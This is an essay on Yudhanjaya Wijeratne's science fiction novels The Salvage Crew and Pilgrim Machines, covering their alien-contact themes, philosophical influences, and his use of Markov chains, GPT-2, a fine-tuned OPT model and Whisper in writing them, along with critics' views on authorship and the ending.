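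Beacon sorts creatures by what they are made of and whether they can produce literature. This gives four classes: functional flesh, literary flesh, functional machines and literary machines. It thinks only literary machines are advanced enough to be worth contacting, so human poets don't qualify, however good their work is.

Beacon learns about people by taking apart an android, Shen. It imitates the geologist Simon to lure Shen away from the camp, then questions him while searching his mind. Annoyed by Shen's stock replies, it complains of "yet another canned response" and tries a harder question, about the United Nations.

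OC does better with a poem about exile, in which he promises to leave and tells Beacon that his people came "to pick flowers, harmless". Beacon accepts the poem as proof that he and other machines from human space can be self-aware. Liptak recounts that Beacon moves him into a ship and gives him a map of interstellar space and directions for some advanced technologies. By the last pages, OC is preparing to lead the fleets of humanity's governments and companies out to meet other minds like Beacon.

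The Stranger, in *Pilgrim Machines*, is easier to deal with. The same Goodreads reviewer places it in a civilisation of ship minds that always travel between the stars, and another reader describes it as a pilgrim looking for wonders and stories. It invites the *Blue Cherry Blossom* to follow without setting her a test, introduces her to older beings, and leaves her to work out how to talk to it along the way.

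### Using words without understanding them

Wijeratne wanted the first conversation between OC and Beacon to avoid what he calls "endless tables of character vectors". In his foreword, he explains that he based the conversation's opening on work by the mathematician Carl DeVito and the linguist R. T. Oehrle, who had tried to design a language for two alien societies. He kept the assumptions behind their language, but not the language. These assumptions are that both sides can count, know the chemical elements, have measured how matter behaves as a solid, liquid or gas, and can do chemical calculations.

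Two strangers who share numbers could build a conversation from them. The number 1 can stand for hydrogen, which has one proton, and 8 for oxygen, which has eight. Two hydrogens and an oxygen make water, and its freezing and boiling points give both sides a temperature scale. But this method cannot explain what exile is, or why anyone would write a poem about it.

Wijeratne turned to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom he considers arguably the most important philosopher of the twentieth century. In his later work, Wittgenstein compared speaking to playing games. A builder shouts "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. The word gets its meaning from the job they are doing together, and someone who had memorised a definition but had never seen anything built would miss much of that meaning. Chemistry could give two species a first game of this kind. Wijeratne also lists Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus*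 among the book's influences, having turned to it after a remark at a conference in Mozambique. The *Tractatus* has a different theory, in which sentences are pictures of facts, and this fits the periodic table better than poetry.

His other two influences are novels about aliens who may not understand us at all. In Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006), the human ship *Theseus* reaches an alien object, Rorschach, that answers in fluent English. The ship's crew come to suspect that Rorschach has learned the patterns of human speech from intercepted messages and does not understand what it is saying. Wijeratne singles out these conversations as an inspiration.

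Watts was drawing on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, which The Hindu also finds in *The Salvage Crew*. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook that told him which Chinese symbols to send out when others came in. People outside would think they were talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer running a program could likewise produce perfect answers without understanding them. Critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man inside didn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

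Wittgenstein makes Searle's conclusion harder to accept. If the meaning of a word lies in its use, a speaker who uses it correctly in enough different activities seems to understand it, and it isn't obvious what else understanding could require. Rorschach could still fail by this standard, because it exchanges sentences with people but takes no part in the lives those sentences are about.

The alien in Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961) doesn't use words. It is an ocean covering a planet, and it creates living copies of people from the memories of the scientists studying it. The scientists can't tell whether it means the copies as a gift, an experiment or nothing at all. Wijeratne specifically names Andrei Tarkovsky's film version. Gautam Bhatia, in Himal Southasian, considered *Solaris* the most direct ancestor of *The Salvage Crew*, since in both an intelligence confronts a crew of three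 with their own fears.

Beacon resembles both aliens when it borrows Simon's appearance. It can imitate a human well enough to fool an android even though it doesn't believe humans are intelligent, so in this novel a creature can use another creature's signs without understanding that creature. Beacon eventually explains what it wants, but Lem's scientists never get such an explanation from the ocean.

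OC has a milder version of the problem with his own crew. Wijeratne prints all of OC's speech in capital letters and his narration in ordinary type. Hendel noticed that this makes even OC's words of comfort come across as shouting. The crew hear a loud machine instead of the witty, worried man readers know from his narration.

In *Pilgrim Machines*, Beacon shares a language that has what Wijeratne's afterword calls a "topography of conversation". He took the idea from the video game *Outer Wilds*, in which an extinct species wrote in spirals and attached each reply to the remark it answered. This layout lets a reader see the shape of an argument before translating it.

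### Weather, fights and poems from a program

Wijeratne also used real programs to help write the books. He first hoped to build an engine to simulate a whole world, in which people, weather and objects would produce stories by themselves, as in the games *Dwarf Fortress* and *RimWorld*. He gave up after a few months because he expected to end up with a poor copy of *RimWorld*, but he kept the parts that worked.

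He adapted another programmer's planet generator to make Urmahon Beta. For the weather he wrote a Markov chain, which is a list of possible states with the probability of moving from each one to the next. Here is an invented example with three kinds of weather:

| Today | Clear tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Storm tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Rain | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Storm | 0% | 60% | 40% |

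Suppose it is raining. The program picks a random number from 1 to 100. Anything up to 30 gives a clear day, 31 to 70 gives more rain, and 71 or above gives a storm. It then moves to the row for the new weather and picks again. Each pick depends only on the current weather, yet the results look natural because a storm can't follow a clear day without rain in between. The chance of a storm two days after a clear day is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Over a long period, about 40 per cent of days will be clear, 40 per cent rainy and 20 per cent stormy.

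Wijeratne wanted this kind of gradual change. In an interview with The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers, he described rain getting heavier, turning to thunderstorms and slowly clearing. He used the same method for the characters' moods, and said he didn't decide when Milo and Anna fought. He doesn't think any of this should be called AI, because a Markov chain doesn't learn.

Other programs supplied events and characters, and Wijeratne had to make sense of the combination. Once, the weather program gave him snow, the event program gave him an attack, and the character program gave one of the attackers adaptive camouflage. He concluded that the crew would be terrified because they couldn't see where the attack was coming from, and wrote the scene. The crew's farm and their retreat to medieval wooden defences against giant animals also surprised him.

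Wijeratne compares the programs to someone who keeps holding up cards with ideas on them, and says they weren't really co-writing. Once the programs were ready, he finished the book in about three months and never had writer's block. Planning and writing a book usually takes him a year or more. But he admits that building the programs took more effort than writing a novel without them would have.

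The poems came from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. GPT-2 can use hundreds of earlier words, whereas a Markov chain for weather uses only today's weather. It learned its probabilities from millions of web pages rather than having a programmer set them. Wijeratne used the smallest version, which OpenAI described as having 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

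Wijeratne's first attempt at a poetry generator used English verse from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and God kept appearing in the output. He then retrained GPT-2 on translations of Tang dynasty poetry, mostly poems by Du Fu and Li Bai, which changed its parameters to make phrases and rhythms like theirs more likely. The result was a machine poet called OSUN. In an account also titled *OSUN*, he recalls spending perhaps three hours on the early experiment, mainly fixing code. He gave OSUN an Instagram account, which gained a small following, and later used the machine poet as the basis for OC's verse.

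### Eluwa, Whisper and the later books

In *Pilgrim Machines*, Wijeratne used generated text only for the Stranger's speech, which he wanted to sound "truly other" but still make sense when its grammar broke down. He produced it with a variant of Eluwa, his own model, whose name is Sinhala for "goat". According to his afterword, everything else in the book, "good or bad, is me". He also wrote a program that generates galaxies, mostly to see whether he could, but found real astronomy more interesting.

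In the afterword, Wijeratne calls Eluwa's base model "OPT-3.5", which appears to be a mistake. Backyard Labs, the group behind Eluwa, lists the base model in its repository as OPT, a family of language models from Facebook, in versions with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Eluwa was trained on Stanford's Alpaca collection of questions and answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family generated those answers, which may be why Wijeratne remembered the number as 3.5.

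*Better Question-Answering Models on a Budget* (Wijeratne and Marikar, 2023) describes training Eluwa by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small correction to it. A language model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. If one grid W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, retraining it directly means adjusting a million numbers. Low-rank adaptation replaces W with W + BA, where B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The product BA is the same size as W, but B and A together contain only 16,000 numbers to adjust.

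The computing for Eluwa cost as little as 40 US dollars. In the 2021 podcast, Wijeratne had called models of this type an apparent dead end, partly because retraining GPT-3 would have taken about four million dollars' worth of equipment. Two years later, he could run Eluwa, a much smaller conversational model, on an ageing home computer.

Backyard Labs asks people not to use Eluwa commercially because of the terms of OPT and Alpaca. It is unclear whether this request covers a character's lines in a novel on sale, and Wijeratne doesn't discuss the question in the afterword.

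Wijeratne used a different kind of program for *Choir of Hatred*. He had fractured his hand and couldn't type after surgeons wired the bones together, so he dictated to Whisper, a speech-to-text program that OpenAI released in 2022. He ran it on his own computer. Whisper only transcribed what he said, so its use raises no question about who wrote the words. Most dictation software transcribes South Asian accents poorly, but Whisper worked with his. He added a small three-button keyboard and has since built similar sets for friends who have trouble with their hands.

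Since GPT-2 and Eluwa, language models have gone from producing odd scraps of verse to proving famous mathematical conjectures and doing programming work that would take a skilled person days.

### Who wrote OC's poems?

On his page for *The Salvage Crew*, Wijeratne says he "functioned as a rudimentary cyborg", sifting through thousands of generated poems for ones that were useful to the story and still felt slightly off, as translations can. In *OSUN* he says there were over 800 poems and mentions stitching lines together. In the foreword, he calls his changes "minor editing".

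Stitching a poem together from the lines of many others is much closer to writing than picking a finished one. Picking one poem out of 800 is a single choice, like picking one word from a list of 800. Someone who builds a nine-line poem from the lines of 800 nine-line poems has 7,200 candidates for every line and also decides their order.

The cyborg idea comes from the chess champion Garry Kasparov. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help, and Wijeratne was struck that amateurs who worked well with the machine could compete with grandmasters. The comparison with writing only partly fits. A chess program finds moves its human partner would miss, and the score shows whether they were good. GPT-2 could also surprise Wijeratne, but he had to judge for himself which surprises were worth keeping. In 2019 he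 described the work better, comparing himself to a newspaper subeditor going over a new reporter's copy.

The poets in the training data also have a claim to the verse. Du Fu and Li Bai wrote in Chinese, so the English phrasing came from their translators. Among the samples Wijeratne published in 2019, "Endless Yearning" and "The Hard Road" follow Witter Bynner's translations of Li Bai almost word for word, with some lines missing or moved. In one, the program changed the city of Chang'an to "Baok Sha". Wijeratne expected some rote phrases from such a small collection and was surprised by how few he saw, though he evidently missed some. He told The Creative Penn that he had avoided copyright trouble by using poets who had been dead for centuries, but their translators may have been more recent. These samples don't show how much of the novel's verse is copied, since he had hundreds of other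 poems to draw on.

Farrier, in *Closed Rooms and Oracles*, calls large language models "the archetypal copyists". He is discussing Sam Riviere's *Conflicted Copy* (2024), another book of poems made with GPT-2, and an old hope among experimental poets that language might speak for itself once nobody's intentions guide it. OC's poem to Beacon is a poor example of this, because Wijeratne needed a plea for peace at that point in the story and looked for lines that would work as one. GPT-2 had no information about Beacon and no intention of making a plea.

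It seems fair to call Wijeratne the author of the poems as they stand in the novel, just as someone who makes a collage is its author without having taken the photographs. Beacon treats the poem as evidence of a machine's mind, but the real poem came from a small statistical model and a human editor, and Beacon would have refused to talk to either.

### Does the ending belong to the book?

Hendel thinks *The Salvage Crew* was meant as a comment on whether computer-generated art is valid, and calls it "a fascinating experiment" by a writer interested in how narrative works. But he thinks the experiment damages the story, because the late change of subject "produces a dissonance in the narrative that cannot be reconciled".

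Hendel's objection is partly moral. After protecting his crew for most of the novel, OC goes to work with Beacon, which has tortured them and shows no remorse. Hendel would have accepted this as a tragedy in which OC betrays the best in himself, but OC instead mourns his dead and takes up the historic role he has been given.

Umang Poddar argues in the Mithila Review that a second reading connects the scattered clues, which answers the charge that the ending comes from nowhere. The Runalong the Shelves reviewer agrees that Wijeratne prepared for the ending early, and thought he had earned his "brave left turn". Neither defence explains OC's forgiveness, since a reader who anticipates Beacon from the first poem can still wonder why OC doesn't hate it. The best that can be said for OC is that he doesn't abandon Anna, the only one left to protect.

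Wijeratne's method may explain why critics noticed where parts of the story had been joined. He told The Creative Penn that he had settled OC, the alien and its theory of mind from the start, and that "everything else was basically winging it". The clues Poddar found on rereading could therefore be deliberate. The months of hunger and violence in between came largely from the generators, which had no information about where the story was going.

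Other writers were less bothered by the join. In a promotional quotation that Wijeratne reproduces on his own site, the science fiction novelist S. B. Divya praised a story that "embraces its meta-origins" and has "an ending worth waiting for". Bhatia, in an independent essay, praised the book's range more than its construction. He called the novel "one of the most riotously intertextual" in the genre today, and connected its mixture of Shakespeare, Nietzsche, Tennyson and science fiction in-jokes with growing up in a former colony, where people absorb local myths and English classics together.

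Wijeratne relied on apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random events, to turn his generated incidents into a story. It worked on Hendel, who thought the early crises were obviously random but still found the crew's fate "genuinely devastating".
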